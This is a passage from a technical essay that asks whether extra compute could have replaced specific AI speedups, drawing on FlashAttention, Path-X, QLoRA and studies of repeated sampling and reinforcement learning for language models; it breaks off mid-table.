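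Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022), he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that they contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need a very economical programming language, because each bit the language wastes doubles the search time. He also asks whether any hard search problem has an algorithm that nobody could make ten times faster, even on a selected infinite set of cases. Finding one would rule out further tenfold software speedups for that problem. The human brain is evidence that good guessing methods exist, but it does not make the 1973 search usable.

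### An ant with notebooks

Gwern responds to the argument that, because humans and AI systems are both general-purpose computers, a human could in principle think anything an AI can. By the same reasoning, Gwern writes, an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but "no such ant has ever existed nor ever will". Even if it did, the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant, and somebody would have had to teach the ant how to use them. Extra memory and time are likewise useful to a computer only if it already has a procedure for using them.

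*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a more exact example. People judge whether they are talking to another person after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10^20 bits on a generous estimate. A table could in principle list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable human reply beside each. A computer that looked up its replies in the table would pass any such test of conversation. The table is finite, so the task is computable, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. Anyone who argues about whether computers can converse like people therefore has to discuss the resources they would need.

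Aaronson also considers what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A short program can define the next larger prime and would eventually find it, but no mathematician would claim to know that prime. He suggests that knowing something often means having a way to get the answer "in a reasonable amount of time". By this standard, the shipping company with the 30-hour program does not know how to load its ship by three o'clock.

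But Aaronson might not accept that a tenfold speedup matters in the same way. He is interested in the gap between polynomial and exponential growth, and sets aside small gaps, such as the one between n and 2n steps, for the usual reason that they depend on the details of technology. That reason is weaker when the question is what a particular company could do at a particular time, since the answer depends on the company's machines.

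### Bounded optimality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed judging an AI program by whether it is bounded-optimal, meaning the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, where the value of an action may depend on when it is taken. The paper contrasts this with a standard that requires only that a program eventually find the action that would have been best when it started computing. A chess program can meet that second standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

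This is a demanding standard, since a program fails it if any other program does slightly better. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. Program l meets the looser standard if there is some fixed k for which

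V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every sufficiently large n. In other words, the program is good enough if a machine k times faster would let it match the best program on the original machine. A version for memory gives the program k times as much storage.

The definition resembles the more-compute reply because it also allows better hardware to make up for a slow program. By this standard, the shipping company's original program and the version ten times faster are equally good designs. But Russell and Subramanian add that they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous", which excludes universal search. They are also judging a program's design, and the company can't use a well-designed program to load a ship if it needs a faster machine than the company has.

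In ordinary complexity theory, making a machine k times faster is equivalent to letting the program run k times as long. Russell and Subramanian explain that this is no longer true when the value of an answer changes with time, so their definition uses a faster machine rather than more time. With thirty hours on the old machine, the company would get a correct plan, but long after the ship should have left. The definition also assumes that each step runs faster. A thousand ordinary machines are equivalent to one that is a thousand times faster only if the work divides perfectly.

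A program that doesn't know its deadline can make a one-second attempt, then attempts of two, four and eight seconds, and so on, and submit its best answer when time runs out. If the deadline comes just before seven seconds have passed, only the first two attempts have finished, whereas a program that knew the deadline could have spent almost seven seconds on one answer. Russell and Subramanian prove that a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, if each attempt is the best possible for its length.

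They expect good designs to remain good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds, except on machines so small that a slight change in speed alters which program is best. On such machines, faster hardware can change what a well-designed system does, as the feasibility argument predicts.

### What a rich buyer could have had

The more-compute reply is strongest if we drop its weak form and define capability as what somebody can make a system do with existing resources. The relevant budget is then the largest one, not the typical user's. Gwern notes that companies with millions of processor cores can "compute things totally out of reach of other agents". If the cost of computing halves every year, a tenfold speedup brings a computation within a user's budget 3.3 years sooner, while a budget a thousand times larger brings it within reach ten years sooner. A government that wants to know when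 anyone will be able to do something dangerous should therefore watch the largest budgets, and may see nothing new when a speedup later brings the same ability to everyone else.

This defence is persuasive for work that splits easily across machines, but weaker for serial work, because buyers can get more processors much more easily than faster ones. If 1% of the work is serial, using a thousand times as many machines shortens the wait by a factor of only 91. If 10% is serial, the factor is less than ten, so a rich buyer gains less from the extra machines than everyone would from a tenfold speedup of the whole program.

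### Why nobody ran it

Even a buyer rich enough to pay for a huge computation needs a reason to, and before a capability exists, nobody can be sure that the computation will produce it. Suppose that a laboratory has 20 equally promising methods, that exactly one of them works, and that only a full run at $1 million will show which. The laboratory might have to spend up to $20 million to find the capability, even though in hindsight it might seem to have cost only $1 million. With a budget of $5 million, the laboratory could try five methods and would have a one in four chance of success. After a tenfold speedup, it could try all 20 for $2 million.

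In this example the speedup leads to a discovery, which makes the old, slower run worth doing too. Universal search is the extreme case. The right program may take little compute to run, but not knowing which program it is multiplies the compute by a factor of 2^l. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a related suggestion, that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

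The argument from discovery is about what people would have done, so it doesn't refute the claim that they could have done it. Small trials may also predict the result of a large run, which gives a buyer a reason to pay for one. Some organisations will also gamble, as Google did when it trained a neural network on 16,000 processor cores. The argument is most convincing when a method shows no sign of working until it gets nearly all the compute it needs.

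### Four questions

To decide whether more compute could have replaced a particular speedup, an investigator can ask four questions about the slow version at the time.

1. Could someone have split the work? If a share s is serial, extra machines of the same speed can't match a speedup greater than 1/s.
2. Would it have fitted in memory, either on one machine, divided among several, or with a tolerable amount of recomputation?
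3. Would the answer have come in time to be useful, counting the serial part and the time machines spend exchanging data?
4. Would anyone have paid, given what they knew then and the failed attempts they might have had to fund?

The first question applies only if one machine would have been too slow. If the work passes on every question that applies, the speedup made an existing capability cheaper. If it fails on any of them, and the slow program would have given the same answer, the speedup made a capability usable that had existed only in principle.

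The answers depend on the task as well as the program. The test McCarthy proposed in 1976, a nine-hour run on a KL-10 to process a single picture, passes on every point that applies. More compute was available for that task, and the open question was whether a working method existed. But a robot that had to process ten pictures a second would have needed at least 320,000 KL-10s, each handling about three points of every picture, and nobody would have paid for that many.

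## Experiments that speed up the same computation

Most new AI systems differ from their predecessors in training data, design and chip speed all at once, so it is hard to tell how much speed contributed to a new capability. An experimenter can isolate speed by rewriting a program to calculate the same function faster. If both versions give the same outputs wherever both can run, and the new one also completes a task that the old one did not, the speedup is the natural explanation.

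Experiments that speed up the same computation can settle the weak form of the more-compute reply, but not the strong form, because the strong form also depends on prices and budgets at the time.

The best-known experiment of this kind is FlashAttention, a 2022 program that speeds up attention, the step in a transformer whose computation grows with the square of the input length. Its developers said it gave transformers "entirely new capabilities".

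### The attention matrix

For each token, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token, which gives a score s for each. It then averages all the values, giving more weight to those with high scores:

output = Σ e^(sᵢ)·vᵢ / Σ e^(sᵢ)

N tokens produce N queries and N keys, so the scores form an N by N matrix. The standard program writes this matrix to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights as a second matrix, and reads that back to average the values. At 16,384 tokens, each matrix has about 268 million entries and takes up 512 MiB at two bytes per entry. A model has several attention heads, each with its own matrix, and usually trains on several examples at once. With eight heads and 16 examples, the scores for a single layer take up 64 GiB.

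Developers mostly run these models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's A100, a leading GPU in 2022, has 40 or 80 GB of main memory and about 20 MB of on-chip memory, which is split into pieces of 192 KB and is roughly ten times as fast. The attention matrix is far too big for the on-chip memory, so the standard program spends most of its time moving entries to and from main memory.

### How FlashAttention works

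Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided writing the matrix to main memory at all. Their program works through it in blocks:

1. Load a block of keys and values into the fast memory.
2. For each block of queries, calculate the scores against those keys, and use them to update a running average of the values and the total weight behind it.
3. Discard the scores and load the next block of keys and values.

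After the last block, the running average equals the output of the formula above. Programmers call this technique tiling. Training uses the matrix again when the program works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. The standard program stores the matrix for this step, while FlashAttention stores only two numbers for each row and recalculates the blocks as needed.

Dao and colleagues proved that the result is exact, apart from rounding. They measured the method's resource use on an A100 GPU with a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, processing 1,024 tokens.

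| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but runs 5.7 times faster, because memory traffic was the limiting resource and FlashAttention cuts it about ninefold. Measuring compute only in FLOP would make it look slightly worse.

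FlashAttention's running time still quadruples when the input doubles. In a separate benchmark, one training pass through an attention layer took 148 milliseconds at 8,192 tokens, 587 at 16,384 and 2,339 at 32,768. FlashAttention is therefore a constant-factor speedup, but its memory saving grows with the input, because the extra memory it needs grows linearly instead of quadratically.

Training runs confirm that FlashAttention does the same job as the two older programs it was compared with. The small GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 18.2 with all three, and the learning curves were nearly identical. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Training on eight GPUs took 9.5 and 4.7 days with the older programs and 2.7 days with FlashAttention.

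The speedup was therefore 3.5 times or 1.7 times, depending on which program a developer had been using. The speedup was only 15% over Nvidia's record-setting code for another model, BERT. The smaller figures are the relevant ones because the strong form of the reply is about the best program anyone could have run.

### Longer texts

Dao and colleagues used the savings to train on longer inputs. The small GPT-2 trained in 3.6 days with a context of 4,096 tokens, while Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, took 4.7 days with a context of 1,024. The longer context also lowered perplexity to 17.5, though a context of 2,048 had already lowered it to 17.6. The improvement was modest, with no sudden change as the context grew.

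They also used a language model to classify two sets of long documents, hospital discharge summaries and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and varied how much of each document the model could take as input. The scores below are out of 100.

| Tokens read | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | 52.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
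| Court cases | 72.2 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 79.2 |

Scores on the hospital summaries were 4.3 points higher with the longest inputs than with the shortest. Scores on the court cases rose 8.5 points by 8,192 tokens, then fell. Documents in both sets average a little over 2,000 tokens, but their lengths vary widely, up to 14,562 tokens for the hospital summaries and 49,392 for the court cases. Each increase in context therefore lets a few more documents fit in full, which produces the gradual gain expected in theory when tasks vary in size.

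*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that large training runs had widely adopted the first version, and that the new version calculates the same output about twice as fast. It also lists language models released within the previous year with contexts of 32,000, 65,000 and 100,000 tokens, when the usual limit had been about 2,000. Speed alone can't explain that increase, because going from 2,000 tokens to 100,000 makes the attention matrix 2,500 times as large, while a fourfold speedup of a quadratic step only doubles the length that can be processed in the same time. The change from quadratic to linear memory must have mattered more, along with larger budgets and other changes to the models.

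### Path-X

A task whose inputs all have the same length is better for finding a threshold. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tests for models that handle long inputs. In one of them, Pathfinder, the model receives a picture of two circles and several dashed lines, one pixel at a time, and has to decide whether a line joins the circles. The ordinary version has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 tokens. The hard version, Path-X, has 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 tokens, so its attention matrix is 256 times as large.

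Tay and colleagues tested 11 transformers, most of which used an approximation to attention that needs less computation. All of them learned Pathfinder, with an average accuracy of 72%, but none scored above chance (50%) on Path-X.

With FlashAttention, a transformer scored 61.4% on Path-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two points in a picture are connected. Guessing would score 50%. This result is the paper's main example of "entirely new capabilities", and Dao and colleagues write that it came "solely from using a longer sequence length". The score is well short of solving the task, since a model that solved 23% of the pictures and guessed the rest would do about as well.

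The training procedure changed along with the sequence length. The model first trained for 200 passes through the data on Path-64, a 64-by-64-pixel version of the task. The researchers then stretched its positional embeddings to fit the larger image and trained it on Path-X for another 200 passes. A further 200 passes raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Tay and colleagues had deliberately excluded such pretraining from their benchmark. A fair test of speed would need a transformer trained with FlashAttention but without Path-64, and the published comparison doesn't include one.

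Memory was not the only obstacle in 2020 either. Tay and colleagues describe the result as a failure to learn. Several of their approximate models learned nothing from Path-X despite using far less memory than a standard transformer (about a tenth as much in one case, at 4,096 tokens). This leaves open whether the task needs exact attention, which approximations don't provide.

### Better training, same speed

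Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, came close to running the missing comparison. They used FlashAttention to train transformers on Path-X, with and without a preliminary stage in which the model learned to fill in missing pixels in images taken only from the task itself.

After two days of training on four GPUs without preliminary training, a transformer had not passed 52% accuracy on its own training pictures. It had stopped improving, so more compute wouldn't have helped. With one day of preliminary training and one day of ordinary training, a transformer reached at least 78%. Both runs used the same program and hardware for the same amount of time, so speed can't explain the difference.

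After longer training, transformers with the preliminary stage scored about 88% on new pictures. A model without that stage scored 84.7% using rotary embedding, a different method of recording pixel positions, though the researchers had also adjusted the model's size. Combining the preliminary stage with rotary embedding gave 93.0%.

To save computation in these transformers, Amos and colleagues split each picture into four blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. This covers 10 of the 16 pairs of blocks that full attention would cover. Path-X therefore doesn't require a model to compare every pixel directly with every other.

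### A model that had already done it

Before FlashAttention appeared, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) had already reported 88% on Path-X with a different kind of model, a state space model called S4. A state space model reads its input in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input.

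| Model | Year | Accuracy on Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven transformers (Tay and colleagues) | 2020 | 50% at best |
| S4 (Gu and colleagues) | 2021 | 88% |
| Transformer with FlashAttention and Path-64 training (Dao and colleagues) | 2022 | 61.4% |
| Transformer with rotary embedding (Amos and colleagues) | 2023 | 84.7% |
| Transformer with preliminary training (Amos and colleagues) | 2023 | 88% |
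| Transformer with both | 2023 | 93.0% |

*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reported an even better result, 98.5%, for a successor to S4. The 61.4% result was therefore new for transformers but not for AI, since other models could trace dashed lines in 2022 without faster attention.

S4 gives the feasibility argument some support because it began as an attempt to make an earlier model, the LSSL, practical to run. Gu and colleagues call the LSSL "infeasible to use in practice" because it needed too much computation and memory. Its memory use grows with the product of the summary size and the input length, while S4's grows with their sum. For a summary of 256 numbers and an input of 16,384 tokens, the product is about 4.2 million and the sum is 16,640. In tests, S4 was up to 30 times as fast as the LSSL and used up to 400 times less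 memory. But S4 was also more accurate, so it did more than speed up the same computation.

### What the slow program could have done

Transformers could probably have reached 61.4% accuracy on Path-X without FlashAttention, but with more computing resources. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, a training step for one layer of standard attention took 124 milliseconds on a 40 GB GPU, with a batch of 16 examples of 4,096 tokens each. Standard attention ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while FlashAttention still ran at 65,536.

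However, a user who runs out of memory can process fewer examples at a time. One example of 16,384 tokens needs as many matrix entries as 16 examples of 4,096 tokens, which did fit on the GPU. Processing 16 of the longer examples one by one would take about two seconds, against 0.59 seconds for FlashAttention. A model with several layers would also have to recompute some results or spread them over more GPUs. Even so, for a model small enough to train on a handful of GPUs, the slower method seems to need only a few times as much GPU time.

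The strong form of the reply holds for Path-X under the four-question test. The work can be divided among machines, it fits in memory one example at a time, and there was no deadline. Many laboratories could have afforded the computation, but they lacked a training method that worked.

Researchers also had a less demanding way around the memory limit. About half a year before FlashAttention, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) presented a program that calculates exact attention with much the same running totals. At 16,384 tokens, it cut the extra memory 59-fold for inference, from 1 GB to 17 MB for a single head, and 32-fold for the calculations used in training. In their tests, its outputs differed from those of standard attention by less than one part in a million. A small translation model trained with it reached 62.69% accuracy, compared with 62.59% with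 the standard program.

This program was slower than standard attention, by 13% for inference and 35% for the training calculations at that length. Yet on a single chip with 16 GB of memory, it processed more than a million tokens in 45 seconds, while the standard program failed at 65,536. Lower memory use therefore made long inputs possible on one chip. FlashAttention added speed, processing the same inputs two to four times as fast as standard attention. Rabe and Staats learned after publishing that other researchers had used the central algebra in 2019 for a different purpose, and they suggest that the field had overlooked it.

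### Path-256

Path-256, which uses images of 256 by 256 pixels, is a better case for the feasibility argument. FlashAttention fits the 65,536 tokens in memory, but one training pass through a single layer took 9.3 seconds in the benchmark. Dao and colleagues report no success with exact attention on this task. They scored 63.1% with a block-sparse version, which skips most of the attention matrix and took 0.064 seconds. That version computes a different function, so its success is not evidence about speeding up the same computation. They also note that the paths in Path-256 are shorter relative to the image, which makes the task easier.

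A year later, Amos and colleagues still listed Path-256 as computationally infeasible for transformers, although they had FlashAttention. They had a university group's computing resources and allowed their Path-X runs up to five days on four GPUs. Full attention on a Path-256 image covers 256 pairs of blocks, compared with 10 in their Path-X runs, so the same number of passes would take five days on about 100 GPUs if attention dominated the computation. Large companies had that many GPUs but little reason to use them on a test about dashed lines, particularly when pretrained S4 scored 87.1%.

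### Fine-tuning on one GPU

Memory alone can also set the threshold. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on examples of a particular task. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) report in *QLoRA* that ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-weight model Meta released in 2023, takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory. That is 12 bytes per weight, with two for the weight itself and ten for the adjustments and running averages stored with it during training. Their method, QLoRA, reduced the total to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU.

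QLoRA saves memory in two main ways. It stores each weight in four bits, as one of 16 levels, so the whole model takes about 33 GB. It also keeps those weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones, called adapters. The program converts stored weights back to 16 bits when it needs them for a calculation.

*ModuLoRA* (2023) helps separate the two savings. Fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight model with adapters but without compressed weights took 360 GB of memory. Four-bit weights reduced this to 36.7 GB, and two-bit weights to 21.8 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card. These tests used one short input at a time, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 780 GB figure, but compression clearly reduced memory by the larger factor.

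QLoRA rounds the model's weights and trains different ones, so unlike FlashAttention, it doesn't calculate the same function as the method it replaces. Dettmers and colleagues therefore had to compare test scores instead of outputs. They found that QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning as long as every layer of the model had adapters. When they added adapters only to parts of the attention step, as was usual, it fell short on large models. The result is close enough to a pure memory saving to be useful here, but QLoRA's scores are partly due to better adapter placement.

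Dettmers and colleagues describe their result as a "significant shift in accessibility". That is more accurate than a later survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), which calls fine-tuning a model of this size on one 48 GB GPU "otherwise impossible". The survey's description is reasonable for someone who owns one such GPU. But any organisation that could rent ten 80 GB GPUs, with 800 GB of memory in total, could already fine-tune the model, and Meta had trained it from scratch.

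QLoRA may not have reduced the cost of renting GPUs very much. It doesn't greatly reduce the amount of arithmetic, so ten GPUs that shared the work well might finish in about a tenth of the time, for a similar total cost. QLoRA mainly reduced the number of GPUs a user needed at once, which matters a great deal to a student with one machine but hardly at all to a company with thousands.

The project's chatbots were the same kind of system as ChatGPT, which was already available. The largest, trained for 24 hours on one GPU, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a test judged by GPT-4, though Dettmers and colleagues warn that such chatbot tests are not trustworthy.

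The research itself is arguably more novel. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned more than 1,000 models, including some too large for them to fine-tune by the ordinary method. They found that 9,000 well-chosen examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 from another collection. A large company could have paid for the same study, but cheap runs made it reasonable to try many combinations of models and data without knowing which would yield useful results.

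### Two comparisons from 2026

*AQLoRA* (2026) shows a feasibility threshold between two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, comparing fine-tuning with 16-bit weights and with mostly 4-bit weights. At 7 billion weights, the 16-bit version needed 19.1 GiB of memory and the mostly 4-bit version needed 10.6 GiB, and both were 89.0% accurate. Both fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, so compression saved memory at this size but didn't make anything new possible.

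At 14 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights take up 27.5 GiB and no longer fit on a 24 GB card. The compressed versions needed between 12.4 and 14.3 GiB and scored 91.1% to 91.3%, about two percentage points more than the smaller model. The paper calls compression at this size "not an optimization but a requirement". That is true for the owner of a 24 GB card, but the owner of a 48 GB card has enough memory for the 16-bit weights and may never notice a threshold. Most of these figures come from single runs, but variation between runs wouldn't make the 16-bit weights fit in 24 GB.

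*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a way to free GPU memory without changing the computation. In this kind of training, a GPU alternates between generating answers and learning from them. The software that generates answers normally keeps its copy of the weights in memory even when idle. Releasing that memory during the learning step raised the longest context for one 32-billion-weight model from 3,600 tokens to 6,100. For an 8-billion-weight model, which started with more free memory, the limit rose only from 42,000 to 47,500.

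The guide also warns that one 30-billion-weight model, which occupies about 18 GB when running in compressed form, needs about 80 GB of disk space and ordinary memory while it loads. The user must have that much available, even though the peak is brief. The larger context now makes it possible to train the 32-billion-weight model on problems that take 5,000 tokens using the same hardware, but problems that take 7,000 still require a bigger GPU or a second one.

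## Experiments that give the same model more attempts

The FlashAttention experiments tested whether making a computation faster led to new results. An experimenter can also give an unchanged weak model more compute and check whether it can then do what an improved model does. If it can, the strong form of the more-compute reply holds for that ability, provided that someone could have paid for the extra compute.

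Language models suit this test because they sample each token partly at random, so the same model can give a different answer each time it attempts a question. Because the attempts are independent, they can run on separate machines at the same time, and with enough machines a thousand attempts take little longer than one.

### How many attempts a rare success takes

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

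pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole test, pass@k is the average, over all the problems, of the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of being correct, a user needs k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it, which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
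| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 9 |

Training that raises p from 0.001 to 0.03 therefore has the same effect as a thirtyfold speedup. For a user who can run 100 attempts, the chance of getting an answer rises from 10% to 95%, and the user may well conclude that the model has learned something new.

Average accuracy isn't enough to predict pass@k. A model that solves 10% of a test on the first attempt may have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case 50 attempts would raise its score to 99.5%. Or it may always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the others, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

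### Picking out the right answer

More attempts are useful only with a way to pick out a successful one. Suppose the shipping company has a fast model that produces a safe loading plan once in 1,000 attempts. If a program can test plans against the safety rules, the company can generate 3,000 plans and use one that passes. Without such a test, it would have about three safe plans but wouldn't know which they were. Choosing the most common plan works only if a safe plan comes up more often than any unsafe one.

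Researchers call such a test a verifier. Proof checkers are nearly perfect verifiers, but most tasks have none as reliable, and a small error rate matters a great deal when successes are rare. If the verifier wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans, 1,000 attempts by a weaker model with p = 0.001 yield about one safe plan and ten unsafe ones that pass, while 1,000 attempts by a better model with p = 0.03 yield 30 safe plans and about ten unsafe ones. Running the weaker model thirty times as often would still leave ten unsafe plans for every safe one, so more compute can't replace the better model unless the verifier is very reliable.

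### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used repeated attempts to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could solve anything that the original models could not. In this common method of training models to reason, the model tries each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

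The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six test sets ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to a hard American competition for secondary-school students (AIME 2024). Other experiments tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The original and trained versions received the same prompts and, depending on the test, up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts.

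The trained models did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points on AIME 2024. The original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an original 7-billion-weight model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the original had not solved.

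Yue and colleagues conclude that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but their comparison of six training methods supports a milder conclusion. On 821 problems from the Omni-MATH set, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. With 256 attempts, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the original model, and three of the six were level or slightly ahead. On the easier MATH500 set, all six finished slightly ahead. Longer training did cause a clear loss. When one of the methods ran for three times as many steps, accuracy at 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while first-attempt accuracy rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%.

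Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the original model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case.

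This check makes guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the results, though it covers few of the hardest problems and sometimes accepted flawed reasoning. For example, the paper prints as correct a solution to a problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of object. The model reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905.

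Yue and colleagues accept that the comparison would be meaningless with unlimited attempts, because a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, that program would need about 10^2,500 attempts on average to produce a particular 500-token solution, so it is as impractical as Levin's universal search. Their argument therefore rests on values of k that somebody could run, such as 128 or 1,024. This makes it a version of the strong form of the more-compute reply.

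The same test can also detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above the original model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation therefore improved results beyond what hundreds of extra attempts could achieve, whereas reinforcement learning mostly reduced the number of attempts needed for problems the original model could already solve. The researchers leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the original model.

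### Problems with no success in 256 attempts

Overall scores can hide new abilities if a model loses old ones at the same time, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics on a set of about 7,500 problems, repeating the full set 20 times. They then tested it on other problems, including 265 that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts each.

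After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could solve.

Many of the gains may be luck. If p is 0.002, a model fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time and succeeds at least once the other 40%, so testing the same model twice would also appear to show new abilities. The trained model solved 43 of the 70 gained problems only once. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if training hadn't changed the model, a single success would be equally likely to occur before or after it. The trained model solved only three of the gained problems five or more times, which would seldom happen by luck. The losses are better established, since the original model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

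Even the real gains may only reduce the number of attempts needed. A problem with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.0116 has a 5% chance of producing no successes in 256 attempts, but about 260 more attempts would solve it with 95% probability. The result shows that after training, the model solved some problems it had missed in one batch of 256 attempts, but not that it would have missed them in a few thousand.

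Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. Training uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated p is 1/8, and the chance of failing all 256 attempts is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model concentrate on fewer kinds of solution. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so all the feedback was negative and the model learned only to avoid its usual mistakes.

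A refined version of the method raised first-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. This is close to a pure reduction in the number of attempts the model needs. On AIME 2025, the method also raised pass@256, from 53.3% to 63.3%. That may be an expansion in the range of problems the model can solve, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems in one training run.

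### Where the losses fall

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight training attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Training therefore seldom reinforces the right answer, while updates from other problems change the weights that produced it.

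Zhou reports that, in a test on 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost an average of 654 problems in this range. The average fell to 91 with a method that keeps the trained model close to the original on any training problem the original fails in all eight attempts. These numbers call for caution because the paper's tables give only 201 losses across all the problems, fewer than the 654 reported for this range alone. The results for the original model and the first ordinary training run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the first decimal place on both test sets, although the two papers describe different training settings.

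Chen and colleagues provide better support for the diagnosis itself, because the original model had solved 120 of their 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 attempts. Someone who switches to the trained model needs fewer attempts for most problems but many more for some others. A pure speedup would not increase the attempts needed for any problem, so this kind of reinforcement learning isn't one, even when total pass@256 hardly changes.

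### Small steps that multiply

A long solution fails if any of its steps fails. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to explain how training on simple skills can make a complex task solvable. They invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one puzzle, a model combines two settings of three lettered wheels. It treats A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and adds the letters wheel by wheel, wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B.

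The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single steps, then tested them on chains of two to five steps. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the chains that an original model had failed in all 128 attempts. The researchers counted a chain as solvable if the success rate was at least one in eight. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%, far too high to be luck.

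Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability because, they argue, a model lacks an ability if exhaustive sampling never reveals it. But 128 attempts aren't exhaustive, as their own example shows. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3^5 = 0.0024. At 70% step accuracy, the probability is 0.7^5 = 0.168. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct chain.

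| Steps in the chain | 30% accuracy per step | 70% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
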